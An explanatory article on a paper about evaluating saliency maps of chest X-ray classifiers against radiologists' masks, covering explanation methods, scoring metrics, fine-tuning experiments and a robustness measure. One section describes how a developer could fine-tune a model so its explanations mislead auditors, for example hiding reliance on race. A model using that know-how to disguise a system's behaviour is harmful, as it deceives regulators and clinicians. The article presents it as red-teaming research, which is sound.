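# "Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth" by Hubert Baniecki and co-authors

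## What does it mean to check an AI explanation against an expert's annotation?

*Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* is a research paper on how to test explanations of image classifiers. Hubert Baniecki, Maciej Chrabaszcz, Andreas Holzinger, Bastian Pfeifer, Anna Saranti and Przemyslaw Biecek, most of them at universities in Warsaw, Vienna and Graz, posted it as an arXiv preprint in November 2023. It examines a common test that compares an explanation method's picture of what mattered to a classifier with the region that a human expert marked. The authors argue that the score mainly measures the classifier and the explanation method together, so a bad score is weak evidence against the explanation method alone. To support this, they fine-tune a chest X-ray model (train it a little further) to raise or lower its score, and they propose a measure of how far the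 score can move.

An image classifier takes an image and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. A chest X-ray classifier might return a high score for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and a low one for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Baniecki and colleagues train theirs on CheXpert, a collection of X-rays from Stanford Hospital. According to *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026), it has 223,414 training images from 64,540 patients, each with yes-or-no labels for 14 classes. The labels used in training show whether an image contains an effusion, but not where the fluid is.

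A doctor who sees a high score has reason to wonder what produced it. The usual answer is a heat map, also called a saliency map. An algorithm scores how much each part of the X-ray contributed to the prediction, and software overlays those scores on the image, using hot colors where the contribution was large. The hope, described in Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, is that physicians can then check whether the model relied on the areas they would use or on something irrelevant.

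### How the heat maps are made

Baniecki and colleagues use five explanation methods. Below, *x* is the image, as a list of pixel values, and *f(x)* is the model's score for one finding.

The vanilla gradient is the simplest. It is the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel:

$$g_{\text{VG}}(f,x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

The gradient method gives a pixel a large value if a tiny change in its brightness would change the score a lot. But a pixel can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the method gives the input no credit, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0.

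Their remedy is Integrated Gradients. Pick a neutral baseline image *x′*, such as an all-black one, fade from it to the real image in a straight line, and add up the gradients along the way. For pixel *i*:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. Multiplying the average gradient, 1/2, by the distance travelled, 2, gives a credit of 1, which equals the change in the output. The pixel scores always sum to this change, *f(x) − f(x′)*. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps; Baniecki and colleagues use 20.

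SmoothGrad reduces the noise in vanilla gradients. It adds different random noise to each of several copies of the image, computes the gradient for each copy, and averages the results.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the score backwards through the network. It divides each neuron's share among the neurons that feed into it, roughly in proportion to what each one contributed, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. The shares that reach the pixels form the heat map.

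Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), produces a coarser map. It applies to convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image to produce a stack of grids, each recording where a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the last stack, weights each grid by how strongly the score responds to it on average, adds the weighted grids together, and discards the negative values. The result can be as small as 14 by 14 cells, which software then stretches over the full image. Baniecki and colleagues use Grad-CAM for their opening demonstration and the other four methods for their main experiments, which include a convolutional network and vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches).

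### Two meanings of ground truth

These methods can produce quite different pictures from the same model and X-ray, and comparing them with an expert's annotation seems a natural way to decide which to believe. Stanford AIMI's *CheXlocalize* dataset provides such annotations for chest X-rays. Two board-certified radiologists outlined ten findings, pixel by pixel, on 234 X-rays from CheXpert's validation set and 668 from its test set. These outlines are expert masks, usually called "ground truth" in this literature.

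The mask is ground truth about the patient because it records where the disease is, whereas a heat map is supposed to show what the model used. The two match only if the model based its prediction on the disease.

An AI model often doesn't rely on the features an expert would mark. Radiographs carry small "L" and "R" markers for the patient's left and right side, and Wienholt and colleagues describe earlier work by Zech and others in which a pneumonia classifier sometimes relied on those markers. In a thought experiment based on this work, they suppose that every X-ray with a fracture in some dataset has an "R", every X-ray without one has an "L", and a network classifies fractures perfectly by reading the letter. One explanation method highlights the letter, and another highlights random bits of bone. When both are scored against a radiologist's outline of the fracture, the random method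 scores higher because it sometimes highlights the fracture, while the method that correctly shows what the network used never does.

A heat map can overlap poorly with a radiologist's annotation even when both are reasonable and the model isn't relying on a shortcut. Wienholt and colleagues give the example of cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. A radiologist tends to outline the whole heart, whereas heat maps typically highlight only the edges that best separate an enlarged heart from a normal one.

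Mask agreement is how well a heat map overlaps the expert mask. Faithfulness is whether the heat map shows what the model relied on, regardless of what an expert would have marked. Baniecki and colleagues use "alignment" to mean only mask agreement, which is unrelated to aligning AI systems with human values. A model can be perfectly "aligned" in this sense even when the heat map does not accurately show what the model used. Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their epigraph, taken from a 2016 paper in which Samek and others wrote that "a heatmap always represents the classifier's view" and need not match human intuition.

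Measuring faithfulness requires an experiment on the model but no radiologist. For example, *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) covers one cell of a 16 by 16 grid with the image's average value, records how much the classifier's score changes, and repeats this for every cell. It then checks whether the cells that changed the score are the ones the heat map ranks highest. Measuring mask agreement involves no such intervention. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) notes that localization scores measure agreement with an annotation, not whether the output depends on the annotated region.

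This worry dates back to at least 2017, when Sundararajan and colleagues discussed drawing a box around an object and computing what percentage of the attribution falls inside it. They objected that context can legitimately contribute to a prediction. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, for example, Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf. They reported that no empirical test they could think of would distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the explanation method, and they turned to axioms instead. Masks stayed popular, perhaps partly because they yield a number that is easy to compute and to explain to a doctor.

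### Hit rate and mIoU

Two such numbers matter for the benchmark that Baniecki and colleagues answer.

The hit rate is the share of images in which the hottest point of the heat map falls inside the expert mask. The size and shape of the rest of the hot region do not affect it.

Mean intersection over union, or mIoU, compares the whole highlighted region with the mask. The highlighted region is the part of the heat map above a chosen cutoff. The score for each image is the area this region shares with the mask, divided by the area the two cover together, and mIoU is the average over images. A perfect match gives 1 and no overlap gives 0.

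Two hypothetical X-rays, each divided into 100 squares, show how overlap and hit rate can disagree. On the first, the radiologist's mask covers 20 squares, the thresholded heat map covers 25, and they share 9. Together they cover 20 + 25 − 9 = 36 squares, so the overlap score is 9/36 = 0.25. The hottest square lies inside the mask, so the image counts as a hit. On the second, the mask covers 16 squares, the heat map covers 20, and they share 12, for a score of 12/24 = 0.5. This overlap is better, but the hottest square lies just outside the mask, so the image counts as a miss. For the pair, the hit rate is 0.5 and the mean overlap score (mIoU) is 0.375.

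(For their own robustness test Baniecki and colleagues switch to two related scores, mass accuracy and rank accuracy, which need no hand-picked cutoff.)

### The benchmark the paper answers

In October 2022, Adriel Saporta and colleagues introduced the CheXlocalize masks in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Baniecki and colleagues describe the study as the first human benchmark of its kind for chest X-rays.

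Saporta and colleagues tested seven explanation methods on three convolutional network architectures, using ensembles that each pooled the results of 30 models. They covered nine abnormalities, including lung lesions and edema, and a tenth finding, "support devices", such as tubes and wires. A score of 0.6 against a radiologist's outline is hard to interpret without knowing how another radiologist would score, so a separate group of three radiologists also annotated the test images, outlining each finding and marking its single most representative point. Their agreement with the masks, which two other radiologists had drawn, became the human benchmark.

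Every method fell short of the human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but on DenseNet121, a widely used convolutional network, it still scored on average 24.0% below the human benchmark on mIoU and 29.4% below on hit rate. *Beyond Diagnosis* (Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues, 2025), which reused the benchmark to test general-purpose chatbots, reports absolute hit rates of 59.9% for the network with Grad-CAM and 80.1% for the radiologists on the nine findings other than support devices. Picking squares of an 8 by 8 grid at random would have scored 11.9%, so the heat maps did far better than chance.

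The benchmark radiologists' own results, which Wienholt and colleagues reprint, vary a lot by finding. They marked a point inside a colleague's outline, or mask, every time for pneumothorax and 97% of the time for cardiomegaly, but only 51% of the time for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other matter) and 56% for lung opacity. These were trained readers looking for the same finding as the colleague. For findings like the last two, the mask is therefore one defensible opinion about where the disease is, and even the first meaning of ground truth is less certain than the phrase suggests.

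Saporta and colleagues concluded that explanation methods have limitations that need fixing before medical practice can rely on them. In a statement to the trade press, which Ridley quotes in *Solving the 'black box'*, the team called saliency maps "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". This seems like the right advice for a hospital whether the model or the explanation method is at fault, because a doctor can't use a heat map to confirm a diagnosis if it points away from the disease.

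When a heat map misses the expert's mask, the cause matters to a researcher. The explanation method may misrepresent a sound model, or it may accurately represent a model that relies on the wrong region. Saporta and colleagues interpret their result mainly as a failure of the explanation methods. Baniecki and colleagues reply that it may primarily show poor localization by the models.

Researchers have continued to score heat maps this way. MedicalPatchNet, which Wienholt and colleagues published in February 2026, cuts an X-ray into 64 patches, scores each patch separately, and averages the scores to reach a diagnosis. Its heat map consists of those patch scores, which leaves little room for error about which patches counted. The team still evaluated it on the CheXlocalize masks, where it reached a mean hit rate of 0.485, against 0.376 for Grad-CAM on a standard network and 0.814 for the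 radiologists. The mIoU ranking depended on which cases they counted. MedicalPatchNet led Grad-CAM by 0.069 to 0.052 when they included false alarms and missed findings, but Grad-CAM led by 0.227 to 0.168 when they counted only correctly detected findings, as Saporta and colleagues had done. Wienholt and colleagues warn in the same article that hit rate and segmentation accuracy are inadequate for comparing explanation methods.

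Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (November 2026) used the Stanford masks again in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* On 520 findings, radiologists had a hit rate of 0.888. With the same X-rays and masks, Grad-CAM scored 0.575 on a DenseNet-121 and 0.381 on a vision transformer. The researchers suspect that Grad-CAM suits transformers badly, since its maps for the transformer agreed poorly with those of two other explanation methods. They could not have inferred this from the hit rate alone, because a faithful explanation of a transformer that relied on the wrong parts of the X-ray could also have scored 0.381.

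## Why can one explanation method score well or badly on the same images?

Baniecki and colleagues first show how much the model alone can change an explanation method's score. They kept Grad-CAM, the X-rays and the expert masks the same and changed only the model's weights (the numbers a network learns in training).

Baniecki and co-authors trained a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert, following the setup of Saporta and colleagues. They then fine-tuned two copies of it on the 668 X-rays of the CheXlocalize test set, using the radiologists' masks. The training objective for one copy rewarded heat inside the mask as well as correct classification, while the objective for the other rewarded heat outside it. They scored all three models on the 234 X-rays of the validation set, which they had kept out of training.

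They did this for two findings: atelectasis (partial collapse of lung tissue) and enlarged cardiomediastinum (widening of the central part of the chest, which holds the heart and great vessels). To check that the copies could still classify, they report AUC, the chance that a model scores a random X-ray with the finding higher than a random X-ray without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

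| Finding | Model | Grad-CAM hit rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | Original | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Atelectasis | Heat pulled into the mask | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Atelectasis | Heat pushed out of the mask | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Original | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Heat pulled into the mask | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Heat pushed out of the mask | 0.00 | 0.87 |

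The validation set has 80 X-rays with atelectasis, so those hit rates mean about 9, 46 and 2 hits. A hospital comparing the three atelectasis models by AUC would see almost no difference, yet the same explanation method appears to work fairly well on one model and hardly at all on another.

The original atelectasis model is an odd starting point, though, because its hit rate of 0.11 is close to the 11.9% that random guessing scored across nine findings in Gosai and colleagues' comparison. Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge that their baselines differ from those of Saporta and colleagues, and suggest that the two teams may have trained the models and computed the heat maps differently. Baniecki's team also trained each model with a single random seed. The gaps between the copies are large enough that fixing either problem seems unlikely to eliminate them.

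The jump to 0.93 for enlarged cardiomediastinum is probably less impressive than it looks, because the mediastinum sits in the middle of nearly every chest X-ray. A model could score well by always putting its heat there, without locating anything. Better localization also doesn't explain the rise in AUC from 0.83 to 0.87, because the copy with its heat outside the mask improved by the same amount. The extra training is a likelier cause, since about 45% of the fine-tuning X-rays had this finding, compared with 3% of the original training set.

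### What the demonstration proves

The argument is easiest to see with the score written out:

$$\text{score} = \mathcal{D}\big(g(f,x),\,M(x)\big)$$

Baniecki and colleagues changed only the model, keeping the explanation method, the X-rays, the expert masks and the measure of agreement with those masks the same. The hit rate for atelectasis ranged from 0.03 to 0.58. A low score therefore can't be blamed on the explanation method alone, because the same method might have scored well with a different model.

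This is sound, but Baniecki and colleagues go further in the abstract, where they claim that such evaluations *primarily* measure the quality of the models. Their demonstration doesn't support that, because changing the explanation method also changes the scores, as Saporta and colleagues found when they held the model fixed. Showing that the model matters more would require comparing how much scores vary across ordinary models with how much they vary across explanation methods. The two copies in the demonstration were deliberately trained to extremes, so they show how much scores can vary between models but not how much they typically do. The experiment does support a weaker claim made elsewhere in the paper, that the benchmark scores the model–explanation pipeline (the model and the explanation method taken together).

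Saporta and colleagues had already acknowledged in their introduction that poor localization might come from either the model or the explanation method. Their single models scored below their 30-model ensembles on mIoU for all ten findings, which is some evidence that the model matters. Pooling heat maps also smooths out noise, however, which may account for part of the difference. Baniecki and colleagues show how large the model's effect can be, and that it can occur with hardly any change in AUC.

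The benchmark's comparison of seven explanation methods is more reliable. When all seven explain the same model, the model can't be the reason that Grad-CAM beat the other six. But the model could still be the reason that the methods did worse than radiologists. The highest-scoring method also isn't necessarily the most faithful, since a faithful explanation of the fracture classifier that reads the letter "R" would highlight that letter and score badly.

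The ranking of explanation methods may also depend on which model the researchers chose. The demonstration can't show whether it does, because it included only one method, Grad-CAM.

### Do ordinary models use what experts mark?

We can't learn much about the models in a normal benchmark from deliberately altered ones. In a normal benchmark, it is reasonable to attribute a low score to the model rather than the explanation method only if ordinary training often produces models that rely on parts of an image an expert wouldn't mark. Baniecki and colleagues cite several studies to argue that it does.

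The most direct evidence comes from a study of mammograms, *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022). Seven radiologists marked up to three of the most suspicious regions in each image from 120 exams. Makino and colleagues then blurred the inside of those regions, everything outside them, or the whole image, and measured how well neural networks could still separate malignant cases from the rest.

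For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, blurring only the area outside the marked regions impaired the networks about as much as blurring the whole image, while blurring only the inside impaired them less. The networks were evidently using fine detail scattered across the breast. For microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium), the networks depended mainly on the marked regions under mild blur, but detail outside them also mattered under heavy blur.

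This experiment is useful because it involves no explanation method. The researchers changed the image and observed the prediction, so a bad heat map can't have caused the result. However, much of the drop in performance came from showing the original networks a kind of image they hadn't been trained on. When Makino and colleagues trained networks on blurred images, those networks separated soft tissue cases about as well as the originals had on sharp ones. Blurring the outside also makes far more of the image unfamiliar than blurring a few small regions does. The study also had only 30 malignant soft tissue lesions.

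Whether relying on unmarked detail is a fault depends on the detail. Ten radiologists judged soft tissue lesions almost as well on blurred mammograms as on unblurred ones, and Makino and colleagues conclude that the fine detail the networks used for these lesions was spurious. For microcalcifications, they leave open whether the networks had found a new sign of disease. Baniecki and colleagues are less concerned about such reliance, and argue that a model that uses something experts don't is often desirable because people may learn from it.

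Radiologists can disagree about where a disease is, but artificial data may not give a reliable ground truth either. For graph neural networks, which take a set of linked nodes as input (the atoms in a molecule, for example), researchers build graphs in which a known pattern determines the label. They then treat that pattern as the correct explanation. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) experimented with three synthetic datasets in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. According to Baniecki and colleagues' summary, they found that networks don't necessarily use the important features that the designers built in.

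*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) shows how this can happen in a common benchmark where the official explanation is a "house", a square with a triangle on top. The house leads the network to the right label in nearly all cases, but so does the square alone, and so does the triangle. An explanation method that correctly highlighted only the triangle would score lower for leaving out the square. The 2021 paper proposes searching for the smallest pattern that works for the network being tested, which makes the ground truth depend on the model.

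Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, found that explanations can change even when nobody means to change them. They trained the same DenseNet-121 several times to detect edema (excess fluid in the lungs) on chest X-rays, changing only details such as the random seed. The models were about equally accurate, at around 76%. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell, from an explanation alone, which of two models it came from. If *a* is that classifier's accuracy, consistency is

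$$C = 1 - 2\,|a - 0.5|$$

averaged over pairs of models. Indistinguishable explanations give *a* = 0.5 and a consistency of 1, and perfectly distinguishable ones give 0. For SHAP, a method that estimates each input's contribution to the prediction, consistency was 0.33. For Integrated Gradients it was 0.17. The simple classifier was thus right about 83% and 92% of the time.

Watson and colleagues conclude that deep learning models are at fault rather than the explanations, and Baniecki and colleagues cite this conclusion against Saporta and colleagues. The conclusion is weaker than it sounds because it assumes that the explanations were faithful, in which case only the models could have caused the differences. A classifier can also detect a faint but regular difference, so a consistency of 0.33 doesn't mean that two-thirds of each heat map moved. Watson and colleagues didn't compare the explanations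 with expert masks, so their result doesn't show how much a hit rate would vary between seeds.

### A different model, or only a different heat map?

AUC can stay the same while heat maps change because AUC depends only on a model's outputs, and different computations can produce the same outputs. Suppose two pixels have the same brightness in every X-ray a hospital takes. If one model uses only the left pixel and another uses only the right pixel in the same way, they would give identical scores on every X-ray, but the vanilla gradient would put all the credit on the left pixel for the first model and on the right pixel for the second.

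In that example both heat maps are correct, because the models use different pixels. The same may be true of the fine-tuned X-ray models. Perhaps the copy whose heat map highlights the area inside the mask learned to use the diseased area, and the copy whose heat map highlights the area outside it learned to use something else that tends to appear with the disease.

Fine-tuning may instead have changed only the heat map and left the model's use of the image mostly alone. This could happen with Grad-CAM because it treats a cell in the corner of the network's last grid as the corner of the image. In a deep network, each of those cells can draw on a large part of the image, so training could move information about the lung into a corner cell. The heat map would then highlight the corner while the prediction still depended on the lung.

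If the models changed what they relied on, Grad-CAM showed this correctly and the score reflects the model, as Baniecki and colleagues maintain. If only the heat maps changed, Grad-CAM misrepresented at least one of the models, and the demonstration becomes evidence against the explanation method, which is closer to what Saporta and colleagues concluded. Neither AUC nor mutual information, the other measure of predictive performance that Baniecki and colleagues report, can distinguish the two cases.

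Baniecki and co-authors adapted their technique from Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), whose paper *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* does include a test. Heo and colleagues fine-tuned photo classifiers to produce misleading heat maps while staying accurate. In one version, they penalized heat on the pixels that had originally been hottest. When they used this version to change the Grad-CAM heat maps of a DenseNet-121, the model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, fell only from 74.4% to 73.1%.

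To test whether altering the network had also changed what it relied on, Baniecki and co-authors disturbed images bit by bit, starting with the parts that a heat map ranked highest, and tracked the effect on the prediction. If a heat map is faithful, the prediction should get much worse early on. They ran the test on 10,000 images, using the heat maps from before and after the alteration, plus a random order for comparison.

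Disturbing images in the order given by the *original* heat maps hurt the performance of the original and altered networks almost equally, so the altered network seems to have still relied on much the same parts of the image. Using the order given by the *new* heat maps hurt both networks less than using a random order. Heo and colleagues therefore call the new heat maps wrong, because they highlighted parts other than those the network used.

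That supports the interpretation that is less convenient for Baniecki and colleagues, but it doesn't settle the question for their models. Heo and colleagues trained their networks to move heat away from the pixels that mattered, whereas pulling heat into a radiologist's mask directs the model to an area that contains real evidence of disease, which it could learn to use. The copy trained to push heat out of the mask looks more like the networks that Heo and colleagues altered. It would take fairly little work to run a similar test on the X-ray models by disturbing the masked area and measuring how much the score changes.

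Heo and colleagues trained another DenseNet-121 so that Grad-CAM would highlight the border of every image, and counted how often this fooled each explanation method. It fooled Grad-CAM on 81.8% of images, but LRP (which they drew at the network's last block) on only 0.4%. The two methods could well rank differently on the altered network than on the original. This is a guess, because Heo and colleagues didn't score the maps against object masks.

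### Who could game the benchmark?

In *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, a survey of more than 50 papers, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) class the technique as "model manipulation", which changes a model's weights so that its explanations change while its predictions stay about the same. They distinguish it from adversarial examples, which change the image, and from data poisoning, which changes the data used to build the model or the explanation. The definition covers both a model that relies on new evidence and one that only produces a new heat map. Strictly, it also requires similar predictions on each image, which a similar AUC doesn't guarantee.

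An attacker needs the model's weights and the ability to keep training them, so the model's developer can manipulate explanations this way, but someone who can only send images to a finished product can't. To raise or lower mask agreement, the developer also needs some expert masks, but 668 annotated X-rays, which Stanford has released publicly, were enough here. Keeping the test images secret wouldn't help much, because the heat maps also shifted on X-rays outside the fine-tuning set.

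A company could use this to make a diagnostic model appear to rely on the disease. A researcher promoting a new explanation method could tune a model so that the method scores well on it. Heo and colleagues imagine a developer whose income-prediction model relies on race. Instead of fixing the model, the developer fine-tunes it so that the explanation no longer shows race as important, then submits it to a regulator. Heo and colleagues tested this on a small scale with census data, training a classifier so that its explanations hid the importance of race and sex, with essentially no loss of accuracy.

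Detecting such tampering may be difficult. Heo and colleagues tried to expose the manipulation by adding random noise to an altered network's weights, but its accuracy fell at about the same rate as the original network's, and its heat maps stayed misleading. SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy copies of the image, was harder to manipulate. On one network, Heo and colleagues had to sacrifice around 10% of top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses) to make SmoothGrad's heat maps convincingly wrong. In their table of defenses, Baniecki and Biecek link only one to Heo and colleagues' attack, a 2023 method by Wicker and others that aims to guarantee that no misleading explanation exists within a given range of inputs or weights.

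## How does the paper's robustness test work, and what did it find?

The Grad-CAM demonstration covered one network, one explanation method and two findings. Baniecki and colleagues turn the same manipulation into a measurement that works for many pipelines. They fine-tune one copy of a trained model to concentrate its heatmaps inside the expert masks (the aligned copy) and another to concentrate them outside (the misaligned copy). They then subtract the misaligned copy's mask-agreement score on held-out X-rays from the aligned copy's. A large difference means that someone with access to the weights can greatly change how well the pipeline's heatmaps agree with the masks.

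Researchers call this kind of deliberate attack red-teaming, and Baniecki and Biecek publish with a group named for it, *MI²RedTeam*. In two earlier papers from the group, they fooled explanations by tampering with data, but here they change the model instead.

### Training the two copies

The aligned copy comes from fine-tuning with an alignment loss, a penalty that shrinks as the heat map comes to look like the mask:

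$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(f,g,X) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in X}\big\|\,g(f,x)_{[0,1]} - M(x)\,\big\|^2$$

The heat map is *g(f,x)*, and *n* is the number of X-rays with the finding. The mask *M(x)* is 1 at every pixel inside the radiologists' outline and 0 elsewhere. Before comparing the heat map with the mask, Baniecki's team sets negative heat values to zero and rescales the rest so that the coolest pixel is 0 and the hottest is 1. The loss squares the difference at each pixel, and it is zero only if the heat map matches the mask exactly.

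For the misaligned copy they invert the mask, replacing *M(x)* with *1 − M(x)*, and leave everything else the same.

Either loss alone could wreck the classifier, so they add it to cross-entropy, the usual penalty for predicting the wrong labels:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$$

The number *α* sets how much the heat map counts relative to the labels. They use *α* = 1, which they found sufficient.

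The inverted mask is a slightly odd target because it favors vague heat maps. If a mask covers 5% of an X-ray, its inverse covers the other 95%, so a map that highlights almost the whole image comes close to matching it. A map that highlights only one wrong spot would mislead a doctor more but match the inverse badly. In an example in the paper, fine-tuning did spread the explanation over most of the image, including areas outside the lungs. The misaligned copy may therefore be some way from the worst case that the team wants it to represent.

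### From two heat maps to one number

The team scores the copies with mass accuracy and rank accuracy, which come from *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020). Mass accuracy is the share of the total heat that lies inside the mask. If *E* is the scaled heat map and *M₁* is the set of pixels inside the mask,

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{mass}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M_1} E_i}{\sum_i E_i}$$

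For rank accuracy, let *k* be the number of pixels in the mask, and take the *k* hottest pixels in the image, *Eₖ*. The score is the share of them that lie inside the mask:

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{rank}} = \frac{|E_k \cap M_1|}{k}$$

The robustness measure, R, is the gap between the two copies, averaged over images:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in X}\Big[\mathcal{D}\big(g(f_{\text{align}},x)_{[0,1]},M(x)\big) - \mathcal{D}\big(g(f_{\text{misalign}},x)_{[0,1]},M(x)\big)\Big]$$

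A made-up image of ten pixels, four of them inside the mask, shows the arithmetic.

| Copy | Heat inside the mask | Heat outside the mask | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.4/3.0 = 0.80 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Misaligned | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 1.0, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.6/3.0 = 0.20 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

The aligned copy's four hottest pixels have heat 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, and only the last is outside the mask. The misaligned copy's are 1.0, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, and only the last is inside. So R is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 for mass accuracy and 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50 for rank accuracy.

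The name is confusing, because a *larger* R means a *less* robust pipeline. R also doesn't account for the original model's score, so an R of 0.60 could mean that the original scored 0.80 and fine-tuning could only lower it, or that it scored 0.20 and fine-tuning could only raise it.

The loss and the scores also measure slightly different things. In the example, the aligned heat map has a total squared error of 1.30, and 0.81 of that comes from the one masked pixel with heat of only 0.1. This pixel has little effect on mass accuracy, which would fall only from 0.80 to 0.79 if the pixel's heat dropped to zero. Fine-tuning therefore works partly to fill in the mask, which doesn't raise either score much.

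### Twelve pipelines

Baniecki and colleagues tested three architectures: DenseNet-201, a convolutional network; ViT, the standard vision transformer; and Swin-ViT, a transformer that compares patches within small windows. They combined each with four explanation methods (vanilla gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and LRP), making 12 pipelines. They left out Grad-CAM because they regard it as specific to convolutional networks.

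They also varied the starting weights, which doubled the number of pipelines to 24. Every model trained on CheXpert, but some began from random weights and others had first trained on RadImageNet, a large collection of radiology images. They tried ImageNet photographs too, but all three architectures classified X-rays better after RadImageNet.

The team then fine-tuned each pipeline in each direction for 25 passes over the 668 test X-rays from CheXlocalize, one finding at a time, and scored the results on the 234 validation X-rays. They used nine findings, leaving out support devices. If every finding had its own pair of copies, that makes 432 fine-tuned models, which is probably why the team trained each with only one random seed.

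Only 10 of the fine-tuning X-rays showed a pneumothorax and 14 a lung lesion, compared with 310 that showed lung opacity. The validation X-rays included eight with a pneumothorax and one with a lung lesion. The team says it aggregated the scores over findings, but not how it weighted them. With equal weights, a ninth of each R would depend on the one lung lesion X-ray. If the team pooled all the images, lung opacity and enlarged cardiomediastinum would supply about 44% of the evidence.

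### How far the scores moved

| Pipeline | R, random start (mass / rank) | R, RadImageNet start (mass / rank) |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, vanilla gradient | 0.049 / 0.058 | 0.033 / 0.026 |
| DenseNet, Integrated Gradients | 0.014 / 0.012 | 0.018 / 0.010 |
| DenseNet, SmoothGrad | 0.043 / 0.037 | 0.060 / 0.046 |
| DenseNet, LRP | 0.002 / 0.005 | −0.002 / −0.003 |
| ViT, vanilla gradient | 0.046 / 0.040 | 0.080 / 0.059 |
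| ViT, Integrated Gradients | 0.062 / 0.045 | 0.098 / 0.086 |
| ViT, SmoothGrad | 0.069 / 0.064 | 0.096 / 0.082 |
| ViT, LRP | 0.013 / 0.010 | 0.005 / 0.002 |
| Swin-ViT, vanilla gradient | 0.035 / 0.028 | 0.069 / 0.050 |
| Swin-ViT, Integrated Gradients | 0.157 / 0.183 | 0.118 / 0.100 |
| Swin-ViT, SmoothGrad | 0.174 / 0.243 | 0.094 / 0.101 |
| Swin-ViT, LRP | no result | −0.005 / −0.001 |

Most of these gaps are small. R is typically below 0.1, whereas the hit rate for enlarged cardiomediastinum in the opening demonstration ranged from 0.00 to 0.93. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because hit rate depends on one pixel per image, while mass accuracy counts the heat on every pixel. A modest shift in heat can therefore turn a miss into a hit. The main experiment also excludes Grad-CAM, whose coarse maps may be easier to move.

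The randomly initialized Swin-ViT with SmoothGrad had the largest gap, 0.174 for mass accuracy and 0.243 for rank accuracy. It is also the most worrying case, because the two copies had almost identical AUCs (0.724 and 0.723, averaged over findings).

Manipulation wasn't always so well hidden, since the misaligned copy had a lower AUC than the aligned one in 18 of the 24 pipelines. The average drop across all 24 was 0.03. The largest was for the randomly initialized DenseNet with Integrated Gradients, where AUC fell from 0.759 to 0.605. R was only 0.014 in that pipeline, so an attacker would have lost a lot of AUC for very little gain.

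R also varied by finding. Among the ViT pipelines, enlarged cardiomediastinum had the widest gaps between the aligned and misaligned copies. Its fixed central position probably made it easy to target here too, and it was among the most common findings in the fine-tuning X-rays.

Mask size probably matters as well. A completely even heat map has a mass accuracy equal to the mask's share of the image, so small masks tend to produce low scores for both copies. This may be why the aligned and misaligned copies tended to score well on the same images, with a correlation of about 0.6 for either score. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, saw something similar with unmanipulated models. Rank accuracy never exceeded about 0.03 on a pneumothorax dataset whose masks cover 1.4% of the image on average, but it was around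 0.3 to 0.45 on photographs of pets, where masks cover 29.7%.

### Are transformers easier to manipulate?

With LRP excluded, the average R for mass accuracy was 0.036 for DenseNet, 0.075 for ViT and 0.108 for Swin-ViT, and the order was the same for rank accuracy. Baniecki and colleagues conclude that vision transformers are less robust than DenseNet on average. This seems to be their best-supported comparison, because both transformers had a larger R than DenseNet in most of the matched cases.

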